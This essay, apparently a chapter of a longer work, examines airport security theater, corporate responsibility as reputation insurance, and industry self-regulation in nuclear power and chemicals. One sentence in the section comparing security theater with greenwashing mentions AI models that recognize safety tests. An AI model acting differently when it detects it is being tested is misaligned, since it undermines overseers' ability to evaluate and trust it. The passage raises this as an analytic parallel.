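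Distrust of the industry can also harm smokers. A smoker who remembers light cigarettes and dismisses vaping as the same trick may keep smoking, which is almost certainly more dangerous. The industry's past deception therefore continues to do harm even where its present claims are true. The practical remedy is to have studies run by researchers the companies do not pay, and to judge the product by its effects on users' bodies. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended minimum standards for research on tobacco products sold as less risky, including studies after they reach the market. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* notes that tobacco companies were also allowed to present to the institute's committee, and argues for explicit skepticism about what they present.

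## Airport screening and security theater

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at American airports, and Bruce Schneier has long described some of its best-known rules as security theater. Unlike tobacco companies, which reassured smokers to sell cigarettes, the TSA earns no profit from reassuring travelers.

### Feeling secure and being secure

Schneier points out that people can be secure without feeling it, or feel secure when they aren't. Their actual security depends on how likely the dangers are and how well the precautions work, while their feeling of security depends on their psychological reactions to both.

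| | They feel secure | They feel insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **They are secure** | Passengers who board a flight without thinking about terrorism | Shoppers who feared poisoned medicines after some publicized cases in the 1980s |
| **They are not secure** | Travelers who drive because flying frightens them | Passengers on the fourth plane hijacked on September 11, 2001, who had heard what happened to the first three |

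In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) put the chance of dying in a terrorist attack on any one flight since 2001 at 1 in 110 million. Driving is far more dangerous, so travelers who feel safer driving than flying are taking a greater risk.

Security theater mainly changes how safe people feel. Schneier considers the tamper-resistant packaging introduced in the 1980s largely theater, because a determined poisoner could defeat it. But the actual risk was minimal, so the packaging brought shoppers' fears closer to that risk.

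### Why theater doesn't need a profit motive

Frightened people want to see someone act. After the September 11 attacks, National Guard troops stood in American airports with unloaded guns. They lacked the training to improve the checkpoints, but travelers could see them. Few travelers can judge such measures for themselves. *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (Schneier, 2008) notes that people who don't understand a risk leave the trade-offs to experts, and some of those who offer protection have their own agendas.

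Fear of blame also pushes officials toward too much security. A useless rule wastes a few minutes of each traveler's time and some public money, but the official who keeps it will probably never have to answer for that. Officials who drop the rule shortly before an attack may lose their jobs, even if the rule would not have stopped the attack. Schneier describes a similar pressure on hospitals that put radio tags on newborns. If a baby were abducted from a hospital without tags, the hospital's lawyers could correctly tell the jury that abductions are extremely rare, but the jury would also hear from the baby's weeping mother.

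New measures also tend to be designed to prevent a repeat of the last attack. After Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoe on a flight in December 2001, Congress banned lighters on planes. At one point screeners had to confiscate 30,000 a day, according to a press article quoted in Braverman's blog post *Security theater* (2007). The TSA had dropped the ban by the time *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), a profile of Schneier, was published. The profile reports that the agency's own head had begun to use the phrase "security theater".

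A security measure prompted by the last attack can still be worthwhile. Airlines installed hardened cockpit doors because of September 11, and Stewart and Mueller found that the doors were worth their cost.

### What covert tests and audits found

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover agents had taken prohibited items, such as mock weapons, through TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, did not confirm the failure rate because the results were classified. But he reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered retraining, as GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015) reports. Tests in 2017 had a failure rate of around 80%, according to an ABC source cited in International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures*.

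The only public sources for both figures are anonymous, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in a 2019 report that the 2017 tests found deficiencies in screeners' performance. The lower failure rate in 2017 may reflect easier tests rather than better screening. Testers may also know checkpoints better than most attackers do, but failure rates this high are still hard to reconcile with any claim that screening reliably catches weapons.

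From fiscal year 2007, the TSA also had officers watch passengers for behavior that might reveal a threat. It had spent about $900 million on this program when GAO examined the evidence in *Aviation Security* (2013). Reviews covering more than 400 studies had found that people detect deception from behavior no better than chance, or only slightly better. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some of the signs they looked for were subjective.

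In a 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, the officers identified high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers had been selected at random, which may have biased the result. The department rejected GAO's advice to limit funding, and Congress later withheld $25 million from the TSA until the agency reported its evidence.

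The TSA cut its list of behavioral signs from 94 to 36 and sent GAO 178 sources to support the shorter list. GAO accepted three as valid evidence, covering eight signs, and *Aviation Security* (2017) found none for the other 28. The TSA ended the program in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers to ordinary screening. Officers had done the work they were assigned, so the program was closer to means-ends decoupling than to a broken promise.

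The TSA has also neglected rules that passengers never see. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that auditors found the agency had failed to enforce its own vetting rules for airport workers at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices. A traveler at a checkpoint would have had no way to notice this failure, though one audit can't show that hidden measures are generally worse than visible ones.

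### The end of the shoe rule

The TSA began making passengers take off their shoes in 2006. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the rule on July 8, 2025, saying newer technology and several layers of screening had made it unnecessary, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). Ali (2025) reports in *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* that the change applied to every American airport, although equipment might differ between them.

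The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, ran covert tests and warned Noem's office that August that the change had created a vulnerability. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department let only 13 people see a key finding, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Noem told lawmakers that the department had carried out all of the inspector general's recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence that it had.

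In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring back its shoes-off rule, calling the rule's removal a "reckless act" (CBS News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy*, 2026). The TSA kept relaxing other restrictions. In September it again let some people without tickets go to the gates (Associated Press, *TSA brings back gate access for some people without plane tickets*, 2026). It was also considering whether to allow full water bottles through some checkpoints (Margolis, *TSA weighs major change to frustrating airport security rule for some travelers*, 2026).

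Officials do sometimes drop a visible measure, at least when travelers dislike it and the attack that prompted it is long past. Duckworth's letter shows the blame they risk. If the inspector general is right, the shoe rule provided some real protection, and the department's assurances about technology made travelers too confident. Yet Stewart and Mueller estimated in 2018 that removing shoes made essentially no difference to the overall risk of a bombing. Both could be right, because weakening one check may matter little if many other things can stop an attack.

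### Mueller and Stewart's cost-benefit test

Stewart and Mueller ask whether a measure prevents enough loss to justify its cost:

*yearly benefit = yearly chance of an attack × loss from an attack × reduction in risk*

The attack here is one that would succeed if nothing stood in its way. The reduction in risk is the share of such attacks that would succeed without the measure but fail with it. Nobody knows the chance of an attack, so they often work backward to the break-even point, where the benefit equals the cost:

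*break-even chance of an attack = yearly cost ÷ (loss × reduction in risk)*

The TSA hurried to install full-body scanners after a failed attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) estimated that the scanners cost $1.2 billion a year and reduce the risk of an attack by 7.5%, and that an attack causes an average loss of $26 billion. Since 7.5% of $26 billion is $1.95 billion, the scanners break even if the chance of an attack starting from an American airport is 61.5% a year ($1.2 billion divided by $1.95 billion), or about six attacks every ten years. After allowing for uncertainty in their figures, Stewart and Mueller found that it would take 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year to be 90% sure that the scanners were worth the money.

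Their paper also states that the scanners must themselves deter or foil more than one attack every two years, which overstates what the formula requires. The scanners change the outcome of only 7.5% of attacks, so to break even they would need to prevent one $26 billion loss about every 22 years.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the same test to three defenses against hijackers.

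| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss from one attack | Reduction in risk | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier at the cockpit door | $13.5 million | $50 billion | 5% | One attack in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | $50 billion | 2% | One attack in 45 years |
| Full-body scanners | $1.2 billion | $26 billion | 7.5% | Six attacks in 10 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | $50 billion | 1% | 2.4 attacks a year |

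The 2018 paper assumed a 15% yearly chance of a bombing attempt and a $25 billion loss. In its calculation, checkpoints reduced the risk by 3.5%, a benefit of about $131 million a year. Stewart and Mueller assigned $900 million of the checkpoint budget to stopping bombers, so checkpoints returned 15 cents per dollar. Behavior detection returned 5 cents and air marshals 2 cents, while the FBI and police returned 69 cents. With the same loss and risk reduction, checkpoints would break even at about one attempt a year.

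In the model, all the defenses together, including alert passengers and the chance that a bomb fails, stopped 93.1% of attempts. If checkpoints caught only 5% of bombers, roughly what the 2015 tests suggest, the defenses would still stop 90.6%. The shoe rule could matter just as little, since an attacker's chance of success would rise only from 6.9% to 8.4% even if checkpoints became half as effective.

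These results depend on rough estimates. Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each measure works, so they turned phrases such as "probably not" into probabilities such as 25%. They also treated the defenses as independent, although they acknowledge that the need to get past a checkpoint makes it harder to build a bomb that works. Checkpoints are therefore part of the reason some bombs fail, and are probably worth more than 15 cents per dollar. The difference between a cheap barrier and a billion-dollar air marshal service is large enough that errors of this kind would not eliminate it.

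### The case for theater

Visible security may prevent attacks that never appear in statistics, because a plotter may see the scanners and give up. Air marshal officials told GAO that the marshals' deterrent effect is "difficult to model, measure, and quantify", according to Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures*. Stewart and Mueller assign half the cost of most measures to deterrence, and estimate that including it raises the overall reduction in risk to more than 98%.

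The absence of attacks doesn't prove that deterrence worked. Stewart and Mueller count 124 cases of planned Islamist terrorism in the United States after September 11, none targeting airliners in the country. Airport security may have discouraged the plotters, or they may have preferred other targets anyway. If airport security did make them switch targets, it protected airliners partly by moving the danger elsewhere. GAO noted that each additional air marshal may deter less than the one before, so the TSA needs some measure of deterrence to know when to stop hiring. Without one, officials could cite the absence of attacks to defend a program of any size.

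Schneier argues that security theater can be worthwhile when fear exceeds the danger, and this defense fits air travel well. He thought that posting the troops with empty guns was probably right because it reassured nervous people that they could fly. The commentary *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* argues that many people would not have flown at all without checkpoints. Since driving is more dangerous than flying, reassurance that keeps people flying could save lives.

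But slow or intrusive screening can have the opposite effect. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, whom Stewart and Mueller cite, estimated that aviation security caused at least 500 additional road deaths a year by leading travelers to drive instead of fly. Stewart and Mueller also saw little evidence that body scanners made people feel much safer. The reassurance argument therefore supports quick, cheap measures much better than long lines, and Schneier himself considers most security theater a bad trade-off.

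### How theater differs from greenwashing

Security officials have trouble telling whether a measure works because attacks are so rare that a useless measure and an effective one will usually have the same record. They may therefore sincerely believe in a measure that does nothing, whereas an oil company can look up what it spends on wind farms before it advertises them. Ignorance is a weaker excuse once an auditor has reported the problem. The TSA's long defense of behavior detection is consistent with sincere belief, though an agency protecting its budget might have behaved the same way.

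Unlike pollution, an attacker can study a visible security rule and plan around it. A measure that once worked can therefore turn into theater while officials carry it out exactly as before. AI models that recognize safety tests raise a related problem. Stewart and Mueller think people exaggerate the danger of attackers adapting, since many terrorists plan badly and learn slowly. In their model, an accomplice on the airport's staff raises an attacker's chance of success from about one in 15 to one in nine. That chance is still low, but the increase makes the lapses in vetting workers more serious.

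Publishing every weakness at a checkpoint would help attackers, so officials have a good reason for secrecy that a company hiding its emissions doesn't. But secrecy can also spare officials embarrassment, and in the shoe case it kept a finding from the agency that would have had to fix the problem. Auditors can partly address this problem by reading the secret material and publishing their conclusions without the sensitive details. GAO did this with behavior detection, and Congress used its report when restricting the TSA's funding.

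## Corporate responsibility as insurance for reputation

A company's good deeds may lead people to judge it less harshly when something goes wrong. Researchers call this reputation insurance. The idea is that a company earns goodwill in ordinary years by giving to charity or looking after its workers, and this goodwill reduces its losses when a product fails or a regulator sues.

Insurance for reputation could explain why companies practice corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary good works beyond what the law requires, even though most studies find that it does little for profits. Minor and Morgan (2011) argue in *CSR as Reputation Insurance* that those studies mostly cover ordinary years. Earthquake insurance in San Francisco would also look like a waste of money if judged by ten years without a major earthquake.

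### Godfrey's argument

The theory comes from Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*. It has three steps.

Good deeds earn a company "moral capital" only if people approve of the deed and believe the company meant it. If people see the deed as an attempt to curry favor, they think less of the company. AT&T supported Planned Parenthood for years, then stopped in 1990 under pressure from opponents of abortion. Supporters of abortion rights could then doubt that AT&T had ever been sincere, and opponents had no reason to thank it for a decision they had forced.

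Second, people use this moral capital to judge the company when it does harm. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, and Godfrey assumes that the public reasons similarly. A good record serves as evidence of the company's character, making it seem less likely that the company was malicious or reckless.

Third, a milder judgment reduces the company's loss, because customers, employees and regulators punish it less and it keeps more of their trust. Ordinary insurers don't cover that trust, because nobody can measure how much a company has or has lost.

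Godfrey also worked out how much a company should spend on good deeds. If it has goodwill worth *L* and a yearly chance *a* of losing it, full cover is worth *a × L* a year. A company with a 2% yearly chance of losing $500 million of goodwill should therefore spend up to $10 million a year. By this formula, companies that are more likely to do harm should give more, so outsiders can't treat generosity as a sign that a company is safe.

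Two studies reported in the Journal of Management Studies give the second step some direct support. Among employees who felt that their employer had broken an unwritten promise, those whose employer had a good social record were less inclined to infer a "bad mind" and more likely to blame outside causes.

### Share prices after bad news

Most tests of the third step use share prices. Researchers estimate how a company's share price would have moved without the bad news, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the news.

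Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, applied this method to 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies from 1993 to 2003. Good works gave companies some protection when aimed at society at large, but none when aimed at their trading partners. This fits Godfrey's first step, since a company that treats its customers well may only be acting in its own interest.

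Minor and Morgan studied 184 product recalls by large American companies from 1991 to 2006. They used ratings from KLD, a research firm that scores companies separately for good deeds and for harmful conduct.

| Company's record before the recall | Recalls | Average change in share value |
|---|---|---|
| Good deeds, no harmful conduct | 19 | +1.1% |
| Neither | 55 | −0.5% |
| Harmful conduct only | 83 | −0.9% |
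| Both | 27 | −2.5% |

Companies that did good in one area and harm in another lost the most, about $500 million for a company worth $20 billion. Minor and Morgan conclude that investors saw the good deeds as cover for the harm. But 27 recalls is a small sample, and the results varied widely. Based on the spread they report, the gap of 1.6 percentage points between the last two rows has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 3.6-point gap between the first and last rows is stronger evidence, but still borderline.

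*The Value of Corporate Citizenship* (Minor, 2015) extended the recall data to 2012 and separated companies' responsibility for their products from their giving to the community. Companies with strong records on their products, such as good quality control and honest marketing, lost about 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points less than companies with poor ones, which saved the average company close to $1 billion. A strong record of giving to the community brought no detectable protection.

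This is nearly the reverse of what Godfrey and colleagues found. The two studies looked at different kinds of bad news, which may explain the difference. Careful quality control is good evidence that a faulty product was an accident, but when a company is sued over something else, investors may have only its general character to judge by. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Smaller fines for bribery

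Prosecutors have more evidence than investors do, so a company's good name should matter less to them. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 in which American companies faced penalties for bribing foreign officials. Companies and prosecutors settled nearly all such cases by negotiation. The study compared each penalty with the revenue the company gained from its bribes.

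A company whose social responsibility score was one standard deviation higher for its industry paid about 30% less. Responsible companies might simply have committed milder offenses, so Hong and colleagues made a second estimate using the length of the legal code in each company's home state. They reasoned that more law at home pushes companies to behave responsibly but has little effect on what their foreign subsidiaries do. The second estimate was a 65% reduction. Both percentages are somewhat too high because the study read them directly from a logarithmic scale, and the exact conversions are about 26% and 48%.

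An earlier version, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), found that responsible companies paid $2 million less in fines than others, although their bribes were no different and they cooperated no more. It attributed the lower fines to a halo effect, in which a good impression in one area influences judgment in another.

In these cases, the lower fine may have been most of the value of goodwill. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017) found in *Foreign Bribery* that companies caught bribing suffered negligible reputational losses on average, so there was little loss to insure against.

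### BP's advertising and the Deepwater Horizon spill

BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign ran from 2000 to 2008, and by its end a third of people in one survey considered BP a green brand. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 206 million gallons of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) examines whether the campaign softened drivers' reaction to the spill.

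"Advertising and Environmental Stewardship: Evidence from the BP Oil Spill" compared BP stations with stations in areas that had no BP station. In the first month after the spill, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, or about 18% of a typical station's margin. Over the five months before officials declared the well dead, the drop averaged 1.1 cents. Sales to drivers with fleet cards, which businesses give their staff to pay for fuel, fell by 4.2%.

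Prices fell less where BP had advertised more. BP might have advertised most where people already liked it, so the researchers used elections to find differences in advertising unrelated to local opinion. Political advertisements crowd out other kinds, so BP had advertised less in places that held more elections during its campaign. Using this method, the researchers found that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in a local media market reduced the price drop by 1.44 cents a gallon, enough to cancel the average loss.

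Barrage and colleagues found no such effect on the amount of fuel sold. Stations may have kept their customers by cutting prices, and people who drive for work may not be typical. Weaker evidence suggests a longer-lasting effect. BP's share of stations fell by about 6% in areas with less advertising, with no detectable fall elsewhere.

The advertising had not made BP's drilling safer. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had also saved the companies time and money. Drivers in heavily advertised areas were therefore wrong if they blamed the spill on bad luck, as Barrage and colleagues suspect they did.

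Goodwill among BP's gasoline customers was also a small part of the total. *Penalties for industrial accidents* puts the company's fines, cleanup and related costs at $60 billion.

### When a good name makes the punishment worse

Godfrey expected moral capital to fail, or even backfire, when the rest of a company's conduct plainly contradicts it. Charity can then look like hypocrisy, and no amount of it could have saved Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. The companies in Minor and Morgan's last row seem to fit this prediction, though the numbers are small.

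Minor also suspected that investors punish hypocrisy when an accident prompts an investigation that exposes a company's giving as insincere. But the significant losses in his data came from companies with no notable community record, good or bad, and companies that show off their generosity would probably have a notable one.

BP's case is harder to reconcile with the hypocrisy theory. Its corporate advertising seemed to protect prices more in areas with many hybrid cars and other signs of green opinion. One would expect environmentally minded drivers to feel the most betrayed, because BP had advertised its care for the environment and then caused an environmental disaster. This comparison did not use the election method, so it is less reliable than the main result.

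Timing may explain part of this. The price data end in December 2010, before the commission published its findings in 2011. While the cause of harm is disputed, a good reputation can make people more inclined to blame bad luck. It protects a company much less once people know that the company acted deliberately, as Volkswagen did when it rigged diesel cars to pass emissions tests and sold them as clean. Warwick Business School describes research in which irresponsible conduct alone did not damage companies' reputations, but a court ruling against the company tended to.

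The protection also seems to wear out. HEC Paris, citing a 2017 study by Shiu and Yang, reports that it quickly disappears after another bad event. Minor and Morgan describe a similar pattern at Boston Scientific. When the company recalled a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) in 1998, its shares rose 5.5% more than expected, perhaps because investors admired its vigilance. They fell 5.7% after a second recall in 1999 and 18.9% after another in 2004.

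The evidence therefore suggests that a good reputation helps most after a first accident with an unclear cause, at a company with no other known misconduct. It is more likely to hurt when people already know of bad conduct or learn that the harm was deliberate. The evidence for the insurance effect is stronger than the evidence for a hypocrisy penalty, because the studies of BP and of bribery both tried to separate cause from coincidence, while the evidence for the penalty comes mainly from a few dozen recalls.

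### Whether insurance makes companies careless

People with insurance sometimes take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a recall would cost a company $100 million, and an extra safety check costs $1.5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a recall by two percentage points. The check saves an average of $2 million a year, which is more than it costs. If goodwill halves the cost of a recall, the check saves only $1 million a year, and a manager who cares only about money will drop it. Lower fines for companies with good reputations weaken the deterrent against bribery in the same way.

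Minor looked for this in the recall data. Companies with strong records of community giving had more recalls than others, even after he controlled for size, finances and industry. Companies with strong product records had fewer. Minor concludes that goodwill made managers less careful.

The data also fit the reverse explanation, that the risk led to the giving, because Godfrey's formula implies that a company that expects trouble should build more goodwill. Telling the two explanations apart would require evidence that companies cut back on safety *after* their reputations improved.

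Psychologists have studied a related effect called moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterward. In a typical experiment, some participants do or recall a good deed, and researchers then compare their honesty or generosity with that of the other participants. The results are mixed, and some replications have failed. Even a reliable effect in individuals over an hour would be weak evidence about a company's safety decisions over several years. It would still add to the economic argument, because a manager who feels entitled to cut corners might do so without calculating that goodwill will limit the damage.

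### Why cosmetic deeds can work as well as sincere ones

Godfrey's argument requires people to believe that a company is sincere, whether or not it is. If observers can't tell a real commitment from a good imitation, both earn the same moral capital. Minor and Morgan note that bad managers can easily copy visible good deeds and publicize them. Barrage and colleagues conclude that a company may have reason to advertise environmental care without investing in it.

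But good deeds become weaker evidence that a company is careful when careless companies copy them. Suppose that half of all companies are careful and half careless, and that careless ones have three times as many accidents. After an accident, an observer who knows nothing else should put the chance that the company was careless at 75%. If 80% of careful companies do visible good deeds but only 20% of careless ones do, a record of good deeds should lower that chance to 43%. Once 80% of careless companies do them too, the chance should stay at 75%. Good deeds then no longer protect any company whose audience reasons this way, including careful companies whose deeds were sincere.

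Observers may be slow to notice greenwashing. Greenpeace and other groups were already calling BP's campaign greenwashing in 2000, yet its advertising still seems to have protected prices ten years later.

Careless companies can copy charitable giving more easily than the work of avoiding harm. A manager who wants to avoid abusive suppliers has to investigate them, find replacements and keep checking, and few outsiders will see the effort. Minor's results suggest that such work is worth the effort, since companies with good product records had fewer recalls and lost less when one happened. A frontier AI company could earn goodwill by funding scholarships or by paying outsiders to look for dangerous flaws in its models, but only the search for flaws could make an accident less likely.

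## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and in chemicals

An accident at a careless company can damage the reputation of its careful competitors. Two American industries responded to this danger by regulating themselves. Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chemical companies adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1989, almost five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people.

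### Why competitors police each other

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much chemical companies suffered from each other's accidents. They followed the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents that killed or injured someone between 1980 and 2000. An average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it.

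Nuclear utilities had the same problem. After Three Mile Island, INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", a remark Barnett and King take from Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees conducted well over one hundred interviews for the book and judged INPO's self-regulation a surprising success.

When an accident at one company hurts the whole industry, every company has a reason to want the others to be careful, but only a weak reason to spend money on its own safety. Suppose that 20 equal companies share the damage from any accident. If one of them spends $5 million a year on safety measures that save the industry $40 million, its own share of the saving is only $2 million. If all 20 spend the money, each pays $5 million and saves $40 million, but each would do better still by letting the other 19 pay. An industry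 body has to overcome this problem, which economists call free riding.

### How INPO puts pressure on a utility

INPO inspects a plant with a team that includes staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like. At the end of the inspection, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO also rates the plant, and in the 1980s the worst rating was 5.

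INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them among the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility has to face peers who know about its problems and whose own companies could suffer for them. Poorly rated plants also get earlier inspections and extra visits to check on their progress. James Ellis, INPO's president in 2010, listed insurance rates among the ways it holds utilities to account, so a bad rating can also cost a utility money.

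The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can go further and close a plant. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, quote Rees, who calls it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice chose to reveal its own assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

### Peach Bottom

INPO met stubborn resistance at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, set out the history in a confidential letter to one of the company's directors in January 1988. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

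INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". Management reacted defensively, so Pate wrote again and then met the chief executive privately in April 1986. INPO inspected the plant again that October, saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

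The NRC had also criticized the plant's management in 1986, but it acted only after a tip on March 24, 1987, that control room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, so it was happening at about the time INPO raised the plant's rating. The company's own investigators heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point, and some had played video games.

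INPO put more pressure on the company after the shutdown. When the company blamed the operators, Pate told a committee of its board that corporate management was at fault. The chief operating officer answered that an outside consulting firm had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems originated in the corporate organization, and that the company had known his view for weeks. INPO lowered the rating to 5 again. It also asked to see the company's interviews with the operators, which the company at first refused to share.

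When Austin forwarded Pate's letter, he wrote that it raised no new substantive issues but that senior management accepted full responsibility. He resigned five days later, and the chief executive left in April. A chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert links both departures to INPO's criticism. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Both reactors stayed shut for more than two years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

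INPO's inspectors recognized the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but their private warnings changed little until the NRC closed the plant and the company began losing money every month. INPO's opinion contributed to executives losing their jobs only after that.

### The argument over secrecy

Critics of INPO object that the public bears the risk of an accident but can't see the ratings or judge how well INPO does its work. People who lived near Peach Bottom, for example, could not look up its rating. Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, also had trouble getting information in 1988. According to Three Mile Island Alert, his administration spent months asking the plant's operator for it, then ordered the operator and INPO to release their files. The operator appealed, then agreed in February 1989 to give the state access to confidential material.

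INPO's defenders reply that secrecy lets operators be candid. An operator may admit a mistake to a visiting engineer if it leads to better training, but not if the admission could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The fear of lawsuits was realistic. After the shutdown, shareholders sued the former chief executive and Austin, and the utilities that co-owned Peach Bottom sued the company.

This argument supports keeping workers' statements to inspectors confidential more than it supports hiding the final rating. INPO could publish a rating without revealing who had admitted what, although managers might then fight over every rating and inspectors might soften them. Peach Bottom gives some support to each side. Pate could be blunt because he was writing in private, but that privacy also let management ignore him for two years without public pressure. Pennsylvania's agreement was a compromise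 that gave a public authority access to the files without publishing them, much like letting government auditors read secret airport tests.

### Whether INPO made reactors safer

On average, American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. A plant that seldom breaks down produces more and is probably safer, but a manager can also raise output for a while by putting off maintenance.

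Ellis and Pate, who had an obvious interest in the claim, told the Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a trade article, lists self-regulation as one of four causes of the change, along with industry leadership, safety culture and first-line supervisors.

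INPO's contribution is hard to separate from other changes. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, just as INPO was starting work, and operators gained experience. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running.

Researchers would normally measure the effect of a self-regulation program by comparing members with nonmembers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly all companies in concentrated industries join at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare to show a trend. Rees's interviews can explain how INPO influenced managers, but not how many accidents it prevented.

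### What Responsible Care asked of chemical companies

Responsible Care is easier to study because many chemical companies never joined. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, required its members to adopt the program, hoping to improve both their conduct and the industry's reputation. King and Lenox report that favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

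The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and other matters. The codes described what companies should do but set no level of performance that companies had to reach. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

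Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. Federal rules required these plants to report their toxic chemical releases. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

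Large, well-known companies that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. They may have wanted help, or to look like everyone else. King and Lenox call the second possibility a "smoke screen", because membership makes good and bad companies harder to tell apart.

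In King and Lenox's simplest comparison, members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved more slowly than nonmembers. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. The study therefore gives no sign that membership made companies better, though it doesn't prove that membership made them worse. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so an association could truthfully advertise a large improvement even if its program had contributed nothing.

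Dirty companies may have joined because they found pollution especially hard to cut, which would make the program look worse than it was. To correct for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used reasons for joining that had little to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the program, even though that pressure did not directly affect what the Louisiana plant released.

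"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" (2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. That is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress, since pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The estimate would be less reliable if companies applied what they learned at one plant to their others.

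### Why accidents may have fallen

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more encouraging result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital, and estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

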